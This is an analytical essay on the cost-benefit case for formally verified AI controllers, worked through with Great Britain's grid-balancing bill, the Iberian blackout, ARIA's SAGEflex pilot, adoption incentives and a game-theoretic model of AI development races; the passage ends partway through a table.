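Importance sampling makes rare events easier to study in simulation. The grid's forecast error exceeds 1,545 MW in 1 hour in 1,000. If an engineer simulates errors with twice the standard deviation, this happens in about 61 hours in 1,000. The engineer then gives each of these cases less weight, according to how much rarer it would be under the original distribution. This saves computing time, but the result will still be wrong if the assumed distribution is wrong. If the forecast breaks down in 1 hour in 100, and the standard deviation is three times as large in those hours, the reserve will fall short in about 1 hour in 400 instead of 1 in 1,000.

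In the blackout example, a chance of 1 in 2,000 would make the perfect proof worth £0.1m a year, and a chance of 1 in 20 would make it worth £10m. A proof costing £0.5m a year breaks even at 1 in 400, so the operator has to judge whether the true probability is higher.

Experience with software suggests that proofs can prevent failures that tests miss. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study which found that 92 per cent of catastrophic failures in the distributed systems it tested began when software mishandled an error that should have been harmless. Code for handling errors seldom runs, so ordinary tests often miss its faults. A formal specification helped engineers find the cause of a bug in the S3 index that had gone unexplained for some time. But S3 had always recovered from the bug automatically, so fixing it avoided little direct loss.

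Brooker and Desai also describe failures that don't fit the usual kinds of formal property. If a brief overload slows a server, its users' programs may resend their requests, which can keep the server overloaded long after the original cause has gone. Such "metastable" failures are among the main causes of cloud outages, and the tools for predicting them are still at an early stage. A million car chargers that all restart after a power cut could cause a similar problem on a grid, even if each charger had its own valid proof.

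Operators have other ways to avoid losses. Engineers can deliberately introduce faults to test whether a system copes, as Amazon did 733 times before its Prime Day sale in 2024. If interlocks and backups cut the cost of the blackout from £2bn to £200m, the value of the perfect proof falls from £1m to £100,000 a year.

### Freedom to optimise harder

Engineers sometimes know how to make a system cheaper but hold back because a mistake would be too damaging. If a proof lets them go ahead, it is worth

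*sC* − *G*,

where *C* is the yearly running cost of the component they improve, and *s* is the share of that cost saved by changes they would have rejected without a proof. Scale matters a great deal here. Making a component three times as fast saves about two-thirds of its running cost, or £0.67m a year on a component that costs £1m to run and £67m on one that costs £100m. A proof costing £1m a year would pay for itself only in the second case.

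One of several examples published by AWS is RSA, a common encryption method that depends on multiplying very large numbers. According to Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster — and faster to deploy*, new code for one of Amazon's processors produces 33 to 94 per cent more RSA signatures per second, depending on the size of the key. The code is faster because it uses a better multiplication method and carefully arranged machine instructions, and the proof shows that this more complicated code still gives the right answer. AWS says such optimisations often needed months of review before it used automated reasoning.

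Amazon also left an even faster version out of its production library because it was hard to verify. That version used a program called SLOTHY, which rearranges machine instructions automatically, and it raised the gain to between 46 and 120 per cent. In a later project on encryption designed to resist quantum computers, engineers wrote proofs that don't depend on the exact order of the instructions, so they could use SLOTHY's output. The resulting code runs 2.0 to 2.4 times as many operations per second as the standard reference code, according to Amazon Science's *Verifying and optimizing post-quantum cryptography at Amazon*.

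In one part of that project, a proof removes a safety margin. The calculations use remainders after division by 3,329, so each number is between 0 and 3,328. The computer stores them in a format whose largest value is 32,767. Cautious code would take a new remainder after every addition to keep the numbers small, which is slow. But nine such numbers add up to at most 29,952, so the computer can safely add nine before taking a remainder.

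Ten numbers could add up to 33,280, which is large enough to overflow. If the numbers are random, this happens only about twice in 10¹⁵ attempts, so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it. Amazon uses an automatic checker to track the largest possible value through the code, and engineers insert a remainder step only where an overflow is possible.

Similarly, Chakarov and colleagues removed copies of data from the authorization engine where they could prove that nothing would change the original. Programs often make such copies in case another part of the program changes the data. The new engine cut the average response time by 65 per cent, which makes it about three times as fast. AWS had earlier reported only that the engine was 50 per cent faster.

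Whichever figure is right, it measures the gain over a much older program. Rewriting that program would probably have made it faster even without a proof, and none of these accounts, all written by Amazon employees, includes an equally careful but unverified rewrite for comparison. They are good evidence that verified code can be fast and that proofs can encourage engineers to attempt bigger changes, but they don't measure how much of the speed is due to the proof.

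A specification can help before anyone has proved the finished code correct. Brooker and Desai report that a formal model of Aurora, Amazon's database system, revealed a way to complete certain transactions with 1.5 network round trips instead of 2. They attribute such discoveries partly to the discipline of writing a precise specification and partly to engineers being bolder when they can check a proposed change.

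These results apply only partly to physical systems. The encryption and authorization code does the same job as before, only faster, so a correct optimisation needn't add risk. But a controller that charges the battery closer to the cable's limit changes physical behaviour and leaves less room for error in the world model. The 2 MW jump in demand that overheats the cable under the certified controller would have been harmless under the engineer's old 1 MW cap.

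Software is also much easier to check against reality. Amazon could test its model of the processor against the processor itself, and compare the new authorization engine with the old one on 10¹⁵ requests. A cooling plant that acts every five minutes would need about 9.5 billion years to make that many decisions, and there is no second plant with exactly the same weather and demand to compare it with.

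The results apply more directly to the software inside a control system. A proof could let engineers speed up a power market's scheduling program, or update it more often, without changing the constraints on the grid. That would help an operator whose solver runs out of time but would do little for a building where MPC already finishes long before the next decision.

### Adding the gains together

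An analyst who calculates these gains separately and adds them up will usually count some of the money more than once. Optimising harder often means running equipment closer to its limits, which is the same as reducing the safety margin. If the verified controller's value already includes that saving, the value of permission includes it too.

Using an improvement for savings also leaves less of it for safety. When the grid's forecast error falls from 500 to 400 MW, the operator can either cut the reserve from 1,545 to 1,236 MW and still run short in 1 hour in 1,000, or keep all 1,545 MW and run short in only about 1 hour in 18,000. A business case that includes both the cheaper reserve and the fewer shortages counts the same improvement twice.

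Permission and avoided losses overlap in a less obvious way. If the operator would never have installed the unverified controller, the proof can't take credit for preventing that controller's failures. If the operator would have installed it anyway, the proof can't take credit for permission. Let *U* be the yearly value of the unverified controller after its expected failures. One formula then covers both kinds of operator:

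*a*(*V* − *U*) + (*b* − *a*)(*V* − *A*) − *G*.

The value of a guarantee has two parts. The first is the improvement for an operator who would have used the controller without a proof, including thinner safety margins and fewer failures. The second is the gain from using the controller where it would not be allowed without a proof.

Suppose, with all values measured against the best conventional optimiser, so that *A* is zero, a learned controller makes better decisions worth £2m a year. Without a proof, its expected failures cost £1.5m a year, so *U* is £0.5m. With a proof they cost £0.1m, and the operator can save another £4m by running closer to the limits, so *V* is £5.9m. The guarantee costs £1m a year and raises the probability of adoption from 20 to 70 per cent. Its expected value is

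0.2 × £5.4m + 0.5 × £5.9m − £1m = £3.03m.

Adding £4m for thinner margins, £4m for harder optimisation, £2.95m for permission and £1.4m for avoided losses would give nearly four times the correct annual figure. The total would be £11.35m a year after subtracting the £1m cost.

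## A worked case on balancing Great Britain's electricity grid

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI often use the British electricity grid as their example. Its costs are public, so an analyst can apply the value formulas to real figures. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public body, balances the grid. Generators and electricity suppliers trade with one another first, and NESO corrects any remaining imbalance. It pays some power stations to produce more and others to produce less, and it buys services such as standby capacity. These payments make up the balancing bill. NESO's *Balancing costs* notes that some corrections are free to consumers, because NESO can also change how power moves through the network.

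### Seven billion pounds or three

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) cites a £7bn cost for balancing the grid "over 2022/3" as evidence that even small improvements could save huge amounts. Seven months later, Dalrymple put the cost at over £3bn a year.

The larger figure probably covers two years. According to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Cost of matching electricity supply and demand hits new two-year high*, balancing the grid cost £4.19bn in 2022 and £7.04bn over 2022 and 2023, which leaves £2.85bn for 2023. Most readers would take "2022/3" to mean the financial year from April 2022 to March 2023, when the bill was little more than half of £7bn. The figures for 2021 to 2024 in this table come from Energy Live News' *UK grid balancing costs drop by £1.4bn* (2024), the next figure from pv magazine and the last from NESO's *Incentives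 BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026).

| Financial year | Balancing bill |
|---|---|
| 2021/22 | £3.1bn |
| 2022/23 | £3.8bn |
| 2023/24 | £2.4bn |
| 2024/25 | £2.7bn |
| 2025/26 | £3.09bn |

NESO has elsewhere put the cost for 2022/23 at £4bn or more. The difference may be the cost of winter contingency contracts, which NESO leaves out of some totals. When Dalrymple wrote, his figure was a little high for the year just ended and about right for the year just begun.

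NESO's *BSUoS Outturn for Mar-26* (2026) lists the monthly charges that recover the cost of balancing. The latest annual total, for 2025/26, is £3.93bn, but this can overstate the cost of balancing because it includes £842m of NESO's own internal costs.

The bill also rises and falls for reasons that no controller affects. NESO calculates a monthly benchmark from the wholesale price of electricity and the amount of wind power, using the relationship between these and the bill over the previous three years:

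benchmark in £m = 28.76 + 0.87 × price per MWh + 23.51 × wind output in terawatt-hours (TWh).

In March 2026 the price averaged £98.28 and wind farms produced 7.1 TWh, so the benchmark was £281m. The real bill was higher, at £373m, partly because more of the wind was in Scotland, where the network is most congested. Over the whole of 2025/26 the benchmark was £2.94bn, within about 5 per cent of the real total, although the gap was much larger in some months.

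Comparing one year with the next is therefore a poor way to measure a new controller. The balancing bill fell by £1.4bn between 2022/23 and 2023/24, which the operator attributed to lower wholesale prices as well as its own initiatives. A company that had installed an AI system in April 2023 could have claimed that it cut the bill by more than a third. A higher balancing bill isn't always bad for consumers. The Energy Networks Association describes a NESO study in which high winds cut the wholesale price from about £94 to about £12 per MWh, but tended to raise balancing costs when the network was congested.

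### What the bill pays for

The breakdown in the next table is an estimate that applies the proportions in NESO's forecast for June to November 2025 to the £3.09bn bill. That gives £2.19bn for constraints, which are limits on what the network can safely carry or how it can run. The National Audit Office's *Delays to electricity grid upgrades risk higher consumer bills* puts the cost of overloaded routes at £1.9bn in 2025/26. The remaining £290m should be for controlling voltage and for inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to sudden changes in frequency.

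| Part of the bill | Estimated cost, 2025/26 | Main driver | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal constraints | £1,900m | More wind power in Scotland than the lines south can carry | Mainly new lines, and some better planning |
| Voltage and inertia | £290m | Too few suitable generators running when demand is low | Mainly new equipment, and some better scheduling |
| Frequency control | £355m | The price of power that can respond within seconds | More competition, and better purchasing |
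| Reserve | £150m | Forecast errors, scarce capacity and gas prices | Better forecasts, and more capacity |
| Energy imbalance | £120m | Gaps between what companies traded and what people used | Better forecasts and decisions |
| Restoration | £60m | Contracts for restarting the grid after a total blackout | Cheaper contracts |
| Other | £215m | Various smaller services | Depends on the service |

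Figures for individual months are broadly consistent with this split. Voltage control cost £15.3m in March 2026 and £34.3m in June, according to NESO's *June 2026 Monthly Balancing Cost Report* (2026). Costs unrelated to constraints were about £70m in March and £77m in June, close to the £75m a month implied by the table.

Thermal constraints are expensive because NESO has to pay twice. If the lines out of Scotland are full, it pays a wind farm there to stop and a gas plant further south to start. In March 2026 it paid generators an average of £7.99 for each megawatt-hour (MWh) they agreed not to produce, and £144.94 for each extra MWh they produced. Moving 1 MWh of production therefore cost about £153.

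Two days that month show how much the cost of balancing depends on the weather and the transmission network. On 12 March, strong winds coincided with many transmission outages in Scotland, and balancing cost £24.8m, the most of any day in the financial year. A week later, on the calmest day of the month, the control room had the same staff and software, but NESO didn't have to turn off any wind farms and balancing cost £2.5m.

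Better decisions can still help with thermal constraints, because someone has to choose which generators to turn up and down, how to route power, and when to take lines out of service for repairs. But these choices can't make a line carry more than its physical limit. Even small faults can be costly. In March, NESO identified nine overheating joints in the network and put their cost at up to £4.8m.

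The official plan is therefore mostly to build more transmission capacity. Ofgem, the energy regulator, estimates that the transmission grid needs about £70bn of investment between 2025 and 2031. The National Audit Office warns that many projects are running late and that constraint costs could reach £7.8bn by 2030. LCP Delta's *Reformed National Pricing Measures on GB Grid Constraint Costs* (2026) estimates that a combination of changes to market pricing rules could reduce constraint costs in 2030 by up to 60 per cent.

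Voltage has to be controlled locally. Gas plants in south-west England help to control it while they are generating, but many shut down at night, when demand is low, so NESO pays some to run. A better schedule might use a cheaper set of plants, but only a limited number are in the right places. New equipment could control voltage without burning gas.

Better forecasts should help most with reserve, because NESO holds it partly to cover forecast errors. In 2025/26 its day-ahead demand forecasts were wrong by an average of 682 MW, compared with 628 MW over the previous five years. Solar power caused the largest errors, because passing clouds are hard to predict. But scarcity can matter more than forecast accuracy. NESO spent £310m on keeping enough reserve in the winter of 2022/23, when supplies were tight and gas was expensive.

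Prices later fell, partly because generators' licences now prohibit a pricing strategy that caused many of the earlier spikes. Offers to produce more power averaged £483 per MWh that winter and £248 the next, according to NESO's *Winter 2023/24 Balancing Costs Report*. Using an optimiser to choose the cheapest offer doesn't prevent high prices when every generator asks too much.

Frequency control has become cheaper for a similar reason. More batteries now compete to provide it, so prices were lower in March 2026 than a year earlier, even though wholesale electricity was more expensive. The £60m for restoration is like an insurance premium, so better day-to-day control would hardly change it.

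### What NESO's tools already save

In December 2023 NESO introduced the Open Balancing Platform, software that can send instructions to many generators and batteries at once. Before that, NESO could instruct one large gas plant much more quickly than dozens of small batteries. NESO says it now uses more than fifteen times as much battery power in its balancing market as in April 2023. Some of that growth comes from newly built batteries.

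The analyst firm Modo Energy estimates that batteries saved consumers £47m in that market between December 2024 and April 2026, or about £33m a year. The estimate covers everything that batteries did there, so only part of the saving is due to the software.

NESO's control room still sometimes passes over a cheaper unit for a more expensive one, which NESO counts as a "skip". ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports that the skip rate for batteries fell from 49 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 38 per cent in the first half of 2026. AI might reduce skips further, but the report adds that some are unavoidable. A cheap battery may be on the wrong side of a congested line, for example.

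The skip rate gives a rough idea of what better dispatch of batteries could add. If batteries saved £33m a year while NESO skipped them about 40 per cent of the time, using them every time might save another £22m a year. This assumes that the skipped actions were worth as much as the ones NESO took, and that all the skips were avoidable.

Better planning of network outages saves more, at least by NESO's own calculations, which put the savings at £329m in March 2026 and £101m in February. The March figure is almost as large as that month's entire balancing bill, so it depends heavily on what NESO assumes would have happened otherwise. The largest item in the March saving, worth £29.8m, was a new way of configuring the network between Elstree and Rye House, north of London, which reduced the risk of a local power cut.

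NESO also credits a group of contracts for network services with saving £118.6m between April 2025 and February 2026. Some of these are for intertrips, which automatically disconnect generators if a line fails. Suppose two lines run south from Scotland and each can carry 1,000 MW. Either could fail, so NESO would normally let them carry only a combined 1,000 MW. With an intertrip on 400 MW of wind farms, it could allow 1,400 MW. If one line failed, the other would be overloaded, but the intertrip would disconnect the wind farms before that line overheated.

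An intertrip therefore releases a safety margin, as supporters of verified AI hope a proof will do. It needs no neural network, and engineers can test its rule by ordinary means.

The baseline also includes machine learning, which NESO already uses to help set its reserve. Comparing a verified controller with the control room of 2022 would credit the controller with years of progress unrelated to proofs.

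### What remains for optimisation, learning and the guarantee

The next table gives estimates of how much of the £3.09bn bill each could still save in a year, before subtracting the cost of new software, models and proofs.

| Source of saving | Low | High | Assumptions for the low and high figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better optimisation | £18m | £79m | 0.6 or 2.6 per cent of the bill, leaving out restoration |
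| Learning, through less reserve | £15m | £30m | Forecast errors fall by 10 or 20 per cent, and the cost of reserve falls in proportion |
| Learning, through less energy imbalance | £6m | £12m | Better forecasts save 5 or 10 per cent |
| Learning, through cheaper constraint actions | £0 | £19m | Better wind forecasts save nothing or 1 per cent |
| A guarantee that lets more power leave Scotland | £0 | £60m | No extra power, or 100 MW for 4,000 hours a year at £150 per MWh |
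| A guarantee that permits control of small devices | £0 | £17m | No effect, or a 50-point rise in the chance of adopting a system worth £33m a year |
| Total | £39m | £217m | |

The total is between 1.3 and 7 per cent of the bill. The high figure probably counts some money twice, because better forecasts and better optimisation would both reduce the same reserve.

The percentages for optimisation come from power markets that changed their methods. SEMO found savings of about 0.6 per cent on the days when mixed-integer programming did better in the Irish market. Reitzes and colleagues found savings of 2.6 per cent after MISO began to schedule all its plants centrally. Both are percentages of the cost of an entire schedule, whereas NESO's bill covers only corrections to a schedule. Better optimisation might save a larger share of the cost of corrections, or a smaller share because NESO already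 optimises them.

Britain could save more if it scheduled all its power stations centrally. NESO's charges covered about 272 TWh of electricity in 2025/26, worth roughly £22bn at the average wholesale price of £81 per MWh. Saving 2.6 per cent of that would save £570m a year. But generators could no longer decide for themselves when to run, so the saving would depend on a change in market rules, as it did at MISO. An existing type of solver could then calculate the schedule.

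The forecasting assumptions are fairly generous. An 8 per cent reduction in the demand forecast error would only bring it back to its average over the previous five years. A learned forecast doesn't need a proof, because NESO can compare it with the old one every day before relying on it.

The figures for the guarantee have the least evidence behind them. The £17m is based on the assumptions that coordinating small devices would save as much as batteries do now, that a proof would raise the chance of adoption from 20 to 70 per cent, and that there is no good alternative. The £60m is based on the assumption that, with a verified controller, NESO would be willing to send another 100 MW south whenever the lines are congested. The £150 per MWh is close to what NESO paid to move production in March, but the 100 MW and the 4,000 hours are guesses.

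The 100 MW assumption affects the total more than any other. If it is zero, the high estimate falls to £157m, and the guarantee accounts for only £17m of that. If it is 500 MW, the £60m becomes £300m, the total rises to £457m, and the guarantee accounts for more than two-thirds. Doubling the improvement in forecasts from 10 to 20 per cent saves only another £15m on reserve.

The lower end seems more plausible. The lines out of Scotland have limits because they overheat and because the grid has to survive the sudden loss of any one of them, not because NESO distrusts its controllers. A proof that a controller would always react quickly enough after a fault could help, but a larger intertrip would do the same. If an intertrip can provide the extra 100 MW, none of the £60m should be credited to the verified learned controller.

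A supporter of verified AI could reply that an intertrip disconnects the same generators whatever the conditions, while a learned controller might adjust thousands of devices by only as much as needed. That could matter when many lines are close to their limits at once. A proof would then be valuable because nobody could test every combination of faults. This is the best case for a guarantee on the British grid. The case would be much stronger if supporters showed, in a detailed model of the network, how many more megawatts a verified controller could move than the best conventional scheme.

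ARIA required a suitable domain to offer a benefit of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The high estimate meets this criterion, but only by counting the benefits of optimisation and learning as well as those of the guarantee. The benefit could grow if new lines are delayed. UA.News' *Balancing Britain’s power grid cost £47.9 million in a day*, citing the *Guardian*, gives a record balancing bill of £505m for September 2026. If the Scottish lines were congested for 7,000 hours a year instead of 4,000, the extra 100 MW would be worth £105m. But any method of moving the extra power, including the intertrip, would be worth more in those conditions.

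### Would a verified controller have prevented the Iberian blackout?

The estimate leaves out blackouts, because the balancing bill doesn't include the damage they cause. Dalrymple's main example is the blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut power across Spain and Portugal for about ten hours. He cites at least eight deaths and damage estimated at billions of euros. The investigation was still under way when he wrote, but Spanish experts suspected fluctuations in renewable energy and problems with synchronising the grid. Dalrymple suggested that AI could help by choosing better times to charge batteries and by keeping renewable power from destabilising the grid's frequency.

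Spanish and European investigators have since traced the collapse to high voltage. Frequency depends on the balance between supply and demand and is almost the same across a whole grid, but voltage varies from place to place. It depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without delivering energy. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. On the day of the blackout they didn't absorb enough, and some disconnected to avoid damage. This left less power flowing through the lines and less equipment to hold the voltage down, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

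A controller that only balanced energy could have done its job perfectly until the disconnections began. Its proof would have remained valid, because its specification would not have covered high voltage. One of Dalrymple's examples of a safety requirement is "never let voltage drop below X level", but in Spain the voltage first went too high. A competent engineer would also include an upper limit, yet the example shows how easily a reasonable-sounding specification can miss an important failure.

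Even with the right specification, a controller would have needed suitable equipment. Under the Spanish rules at the time, most wind and solar farms kept a fixed ratio between real and reactive power, so they didn't respond when the voltage rose. Some conventional plants that were supposed to control the voltage absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Others disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed it. A proof that assumed every plant would follow the rules would not have applied to the grid that day.

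The blackout was therefore mainly a failure of equipment, rules and voltage control. Solar farms can respond to voltage with an ordinary controller at each site rather than advanced AI, provided the rules allow it and someone pays for it. Inspectors can also check whether plants have the right settings for disconnecting.

Formal methods might have helped most the evening before. One of the conventional plants scheduled to help control the voltage became unavailable, and the operator didn't replace it. A verified scheduling program could have rejected any schedule that wouldn't leave enough voltage control after the loss of any one plant. A mixed-integer program with the same constraint would have done so too, as long as its model of the plants was realistic. So the example supports careful modelling and checking but gives little reason to prefer a learned controller.

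It also shows the danger of treating the balancing bill as waste. Britain pays gas plants in the south-west for the kind of voltage control that Spain lacked. A controller that saved £50m a year by cutting these payments might cost far more than it saved if it made a blackout slightly more likely. If a blackout cost £5bn, a rise of one percentage point in its annual probability would cancel the saving.

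### SAGEflex, the Oxford pilot

ARIA's grid pilot, SAGEflex, aims to coordinate millions of cars, heat pumps and batteries, which is a different problem from the one in NESO's control room. PSAL Oxford say these devices could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants. They propose multi-agent reinforcement learning because they think the calculations and communication would be too demanding for one central computer.

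The case for a guarantee is stronger here than in most of NESO's current work, because a million chargers could overload the grid if they all learned the same mistake. The project is due to produce test problems of increasing size and complexity and build a platform for training and comparing controllers. The platform is then due to be adapted to work with ARIA's gatekeeper, which would provide the guarantees that PSAL Oxford say the method lacks.

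The group lists two results from 2026. One is GradMAP, a learning method for coordinating large numbers of devices while allowing for network limits and uncertainty. The other uses reinforcement learning to help AI data centres stabilise the grid's frequency by limiting the power their processors use from moment to moment. The data centres would compete with batteries for part of the £355m Britain spends on frequency control, where competition has already lowered prices.

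The project page doesn't name the baselines for either result. It also reports no comparison with MPC and no controller that has passed the gatekeeper's checks. The planned platform could provide both, since comparing controllers is one of its purposes.

A fair comparison would have to include decentralised conventional control. A central computer can send every device the next day's prices, and each device can use MPC to plan its cheapest schedule. The computer adds up the plans and raises the price in any half-hour when the network would be overloaded. The devices then plan again. Lagrangian relaxation scheduled power stations in the same way, but switching on a 7-kilowatt car charger causes a far smaller jump in power than switching on a 60 MW station.

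Price-based MPC has weaknesses too. If a million identical chargers receive the same price, they may all switch on together, so the computer would have to vary the prices slightly between them. The method may also need many rounds of messages before the plans fit the network. Learning could have an advantage if it needed fewer messages or coped better with drivers who come home late. But price-based MPC also avoids central control, so the difficulty of central control doesn't show that learning is better.

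The balancing bill also leaves out some of what SAGEflex could be worth. PSAL Oxford's $270bn figure is for reinforcing networks worldwide, including local cables that could overload when many cars charge at once in the evening. If coordinated charging let a network company postpone replacing those cables, the saving wouldn't appear in NESO's accounts. To attribute any of that saving to the guarantee, the trial would need a local network with real limits, a price-based MPC controller as well as the learned one, and an operator willing to say in advance what evidence would persuade it to connect each controller.

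## From added value to the incentive to adopt

An operator would need more than proof that a verified controller is cheaper to run before agreeing to connect it, because replacing a control system costs money and the project may fail before it saves any.

### When an operator should switch

As before, *V* is the yearly value of the verified controller, *A* is the value of the best alternative and *G* is the yearly cost of the guarantee. The operator gains from switching if

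(1 − *q*) × *D* × (*V* − *A* − *G*) > *S*,

where *S* is the one-off cost of the switch and *q* is the probability that the project fails before it saves anything. *D* converts a yearly gain into today's money. For ten years of savings discounted at 5.33 per cent a year, it is 7.6.

In the invented example, the verified learned controller is worth £470,000 a year more than the conventional optimiser, after the cost of its proof. Over ten years, that advantage is worth £3.6m today, or £2.4m if one such project in three fails. At that failure rate, an operator who would have to spend £3m to switch should keep the conventional optimiser, even though the verified controller would be cheaper to run every year. If the alternative is a proven conventional optimiser, the advantage falls to £70,000 a year, which, also at that failure rate, justifies spending only about £350,000 on the switch.

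Even an operator that passes this test may do better by waiting. Suppose switching costs £2m today, for an expected net gain of £0.4m, but will cost £1.5m next year because other companies will have solved some of the problems. The expected net gain from switching next year is £0.8m in today's money. But if every operator waits for others to switch first, the cost doesn't fall.

A proof can raise *V* by reducing failures or allowing smaller safety margins. It can lower *q* if projects usually fail because engineers or regulators refuse to approve them. But it does little to reduce the cost of collecting data, training staff and running two systems side by side. How much a proof strengthens the incentive to adopt depends on which of these problems is holding operators back.

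### What utilities say is holding them back

National Grid Partners, the venture-capital arm of National Grid, surveyed 166 utility leaders in 2025. Industrial News' *Utilities get the message about innovation and AI shows survey* reports that 96 per cent of them called AI a strategic focus, and that a skills gap was the chief obstacle to using it. POWER, a trade magazine, reports the same 96 per cent from an October 2025 survey of more than 160 energy executives, which may be the same survey. It adds that 42 per cent were still exploring AI or at an early stage with it.

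Other surveys found different obstacles. In *AI Breaks Out* (2026), the consultancy L.E.K. blames limited data and organisational hurdles. In a survey of 600 utilities reported by Fierce Sensors, respondents worried about training and costs. Disappointing results are another obstacle. Most companies in EY's *How power and utilities companies can unlock AI’s true potential* use AI, but few think it has met expectations. S&P Global (2026) also found inconsistent short-term returns among utilities and oil and gas companies. A proof can't help much if the AI system already works safely but saves little.

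The best evidence about the British grid comes from Lucy Yu, whom the government appointed as its AI Champion for Clean Energy. Yu (2026), in *Interim AI Adoption Plan*, draws on about 80 survey submissions, four roundtables and more than 40 expert interviews. She names four immediate constraints:

- data that are incomplete, incompatible or too slow to arrive
- the difficulty of moving from a trial to full operation
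- governance, assurance and trust
- skills and institutions.

Yu doesn't rank the four obstacles, so her work supports the view that assurance is a major one, but not that it is the main one. One of her two surveys went only to technology providers and research organisations, who may see the obstacles differently from operators.

Yu uses "assurance" to mean clear ways to test, validate and monitor AI systems and to decide who is accountable for them. She says that without it, organisations may avoid even mature technology. ARIA's argument depends on operators being cautious in this way, but clear rules on testing and liability might reassure them without any proof. Ofgem, the energy regulator, has chosen that route for now, and its *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector* proposes good-practice guidance. In her final review, *AI deployment in electricity networks*, Yu calls for clear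 governance as systems become more autonomous.

T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* reports that utility managers on a 2026 conference panel wanted AI to fit their existing software, perform repeatably, explain its findings and leave people in charge. A certificate could help with repeatable performance, but it wouldn't show a control-room engineer why a controller took one action rather than another.

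All these surveys ask about AI in general, which weakens them as evidence about controllers. A utility could rank skills first when thinking about chatbots and finding damaged poles, but assurance first when thinking about automatic control of the grid. ARIA's supply-chain team was well placed to ask about particular controllers, because it interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA reports that the team identified and validated promising applications, but doesn't say how many of the interviewees' companies would pay for a guarantee.

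British companies have adopted a good deal of AI without guarantees. In a Technopolis survey in early 2025, 16 per cent of businesses used AI and 80 per cent neither used it nor planned to. Office for National Statistics figures, which cover businesses with at least ten employees, show that the share using AI almost tripled between late 2023 and June 2026. Few of these businesses are likely to run physical equipment with AI, so the growth is weak evidence of its use in control. The solar forecasts that the start-up Open Climate Fix supplies to NESO are a closer example. Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) reports that Yu's final review credits them with halving forecasting errors and saving £30m a year in reserve costs.

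### Who gains and who pays

NESO recovers balancing costs through charges, so most of that £30m should go to the people who pay those charges rather than to NESO. Yu sees this as a general problem. The benefits of AI are often spread across the whole electricity system while a single organisation bears the costs and risks, so promising applications do not move beyond trials.

Suppose a controller costs a network company £2m a year and saves £10m across the system, but the company keeps only £1m of the saving. Society gains £8m a year overall, but the company loses £1m, so it won't install the controller. A regulator could change the decision by letting the company keep more than a fifth of the saving. A better proof would change it only if the proof also cut the company's costs by at least half.

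Losses can also fall on others, which weakens the demand for guarantees in particular. In the invented example, a serious failure costs £300m. If the operator pays only £30m of that and its customers bear the rest, the unverified learned controller costs the operator £88.3m a year and the verified one £89.5m, so the operator will choose the unverified one. When the customers' losses are included, the unverified controller costs £1.47m a year more than the verified one.

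Incentives can also make an operator too cautious. A public operator that would be blamed for a blackout but gets little credit for a lower bill may refuse a controller that is worth the risk. A proof could help if the regulator accepted it as evidence that the operator had taken proper care. In both cases, the rules on liability and savings affect the demand for guarantees as much as the quality of the proof does.

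### Two developers and three games

In his original thesis, Dalrymple considered the related question of whether rival companies or countries developing the most advanced AI would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the world had adequate defences against dangerous AI. He thought they might if the wait was shorter than 15 years and the guaranteed-safe systems earned more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime.

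His argument uses the Nash equilibrium, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* defines as a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) sets out the model in an appendix. Two identical developers each choose guaranteed-safe or mainstream AI. Winning the race with mainstream AI is worth 1 if there is no accident, and an accident is worth 0 to both developers. The chance of an accident is 50 per cent with mainstream AI and 0.6 per cent with guaranteed-safe AI.

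If both developers make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning the race. If only one chooses guaranteed-safe AI, it has a 5 per cent chance. The loser to a mainstream developer gets 0.1 if there is no accident. The loser to a guaranteed-safe developer gets at least 99 per cent of what the winner gets, because Dalrymple expects the winner to share the benefits widely. With his figures for a successful programme, these are a developer's expected payoffs:

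| Developer's own choice | Rival chooses guaranteed-safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed-safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

For example, 0.475 of the 0.51 comes from multiplying a 95 per cent chance of winning by a 50 per cent chance of avoiding an accident. The rest comes from the small chance of losing to a rival that shares.

Each developer here does best by making the same choice as its rival. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one where both choose guaranteed-safe AI and a worse one where both choose mainstream AI.

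In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better with mainstream AI whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both chose guaranteed-safe AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses nuclear weapons to illustrate how this differs from a stag hunt. If building the weapons costs 1 and a country that builds them alone can take 2 from its rival, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both build them and end up worse off. Deciding whether to use the weapons can be a stag hunt, because neither country wants to start a war if the other won't.

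Dalrymple's remaining game is deadlock, in which the developers prefer that both choose mainstream AI, so neither has any reason to want an agreement.

### Why duration matters more than early profit

Which game the developers face depends on α, the share of mainstream AI's total value that the guaranteed-safe path can still deliver. Dalrymple assumes that the restriction lasts *T* years. During that time the developers earn only a fraction α₀ of what mainstream AI would earn, called the competitiveness fraction here. Afterwards they earn everything. With future income discounted,

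α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ,

where γ = 1/1.0533.

The term γᵀ is the share of the total value that arrives after the restriction ends. For a ten-year restriction, it is 59 per cent, so α is 59 per cent even if guaranteed-safe AI earns nothing during that time. With the appendix's competitiveness fraction of 16.9 per cent, α rises only to 66 per cent.

With these payoffs, the game is a deadlock if α is below about 28 per cent, a prisoner's dilemma between 28 and 51 per cent, and a stag hunt above that. The next table applies these limits to three points that Dalrymple marks on his chart and to a programme that only just reaches his goals.

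| Case | Years | Competitiveness fraction, α₀ | α | α if α₀ were zero | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception before the programme | 30 | 3% | 23% | 21% | Deadlock |
| Perception after success | 13 | 6% | 54% | 51% | Stag hunt |
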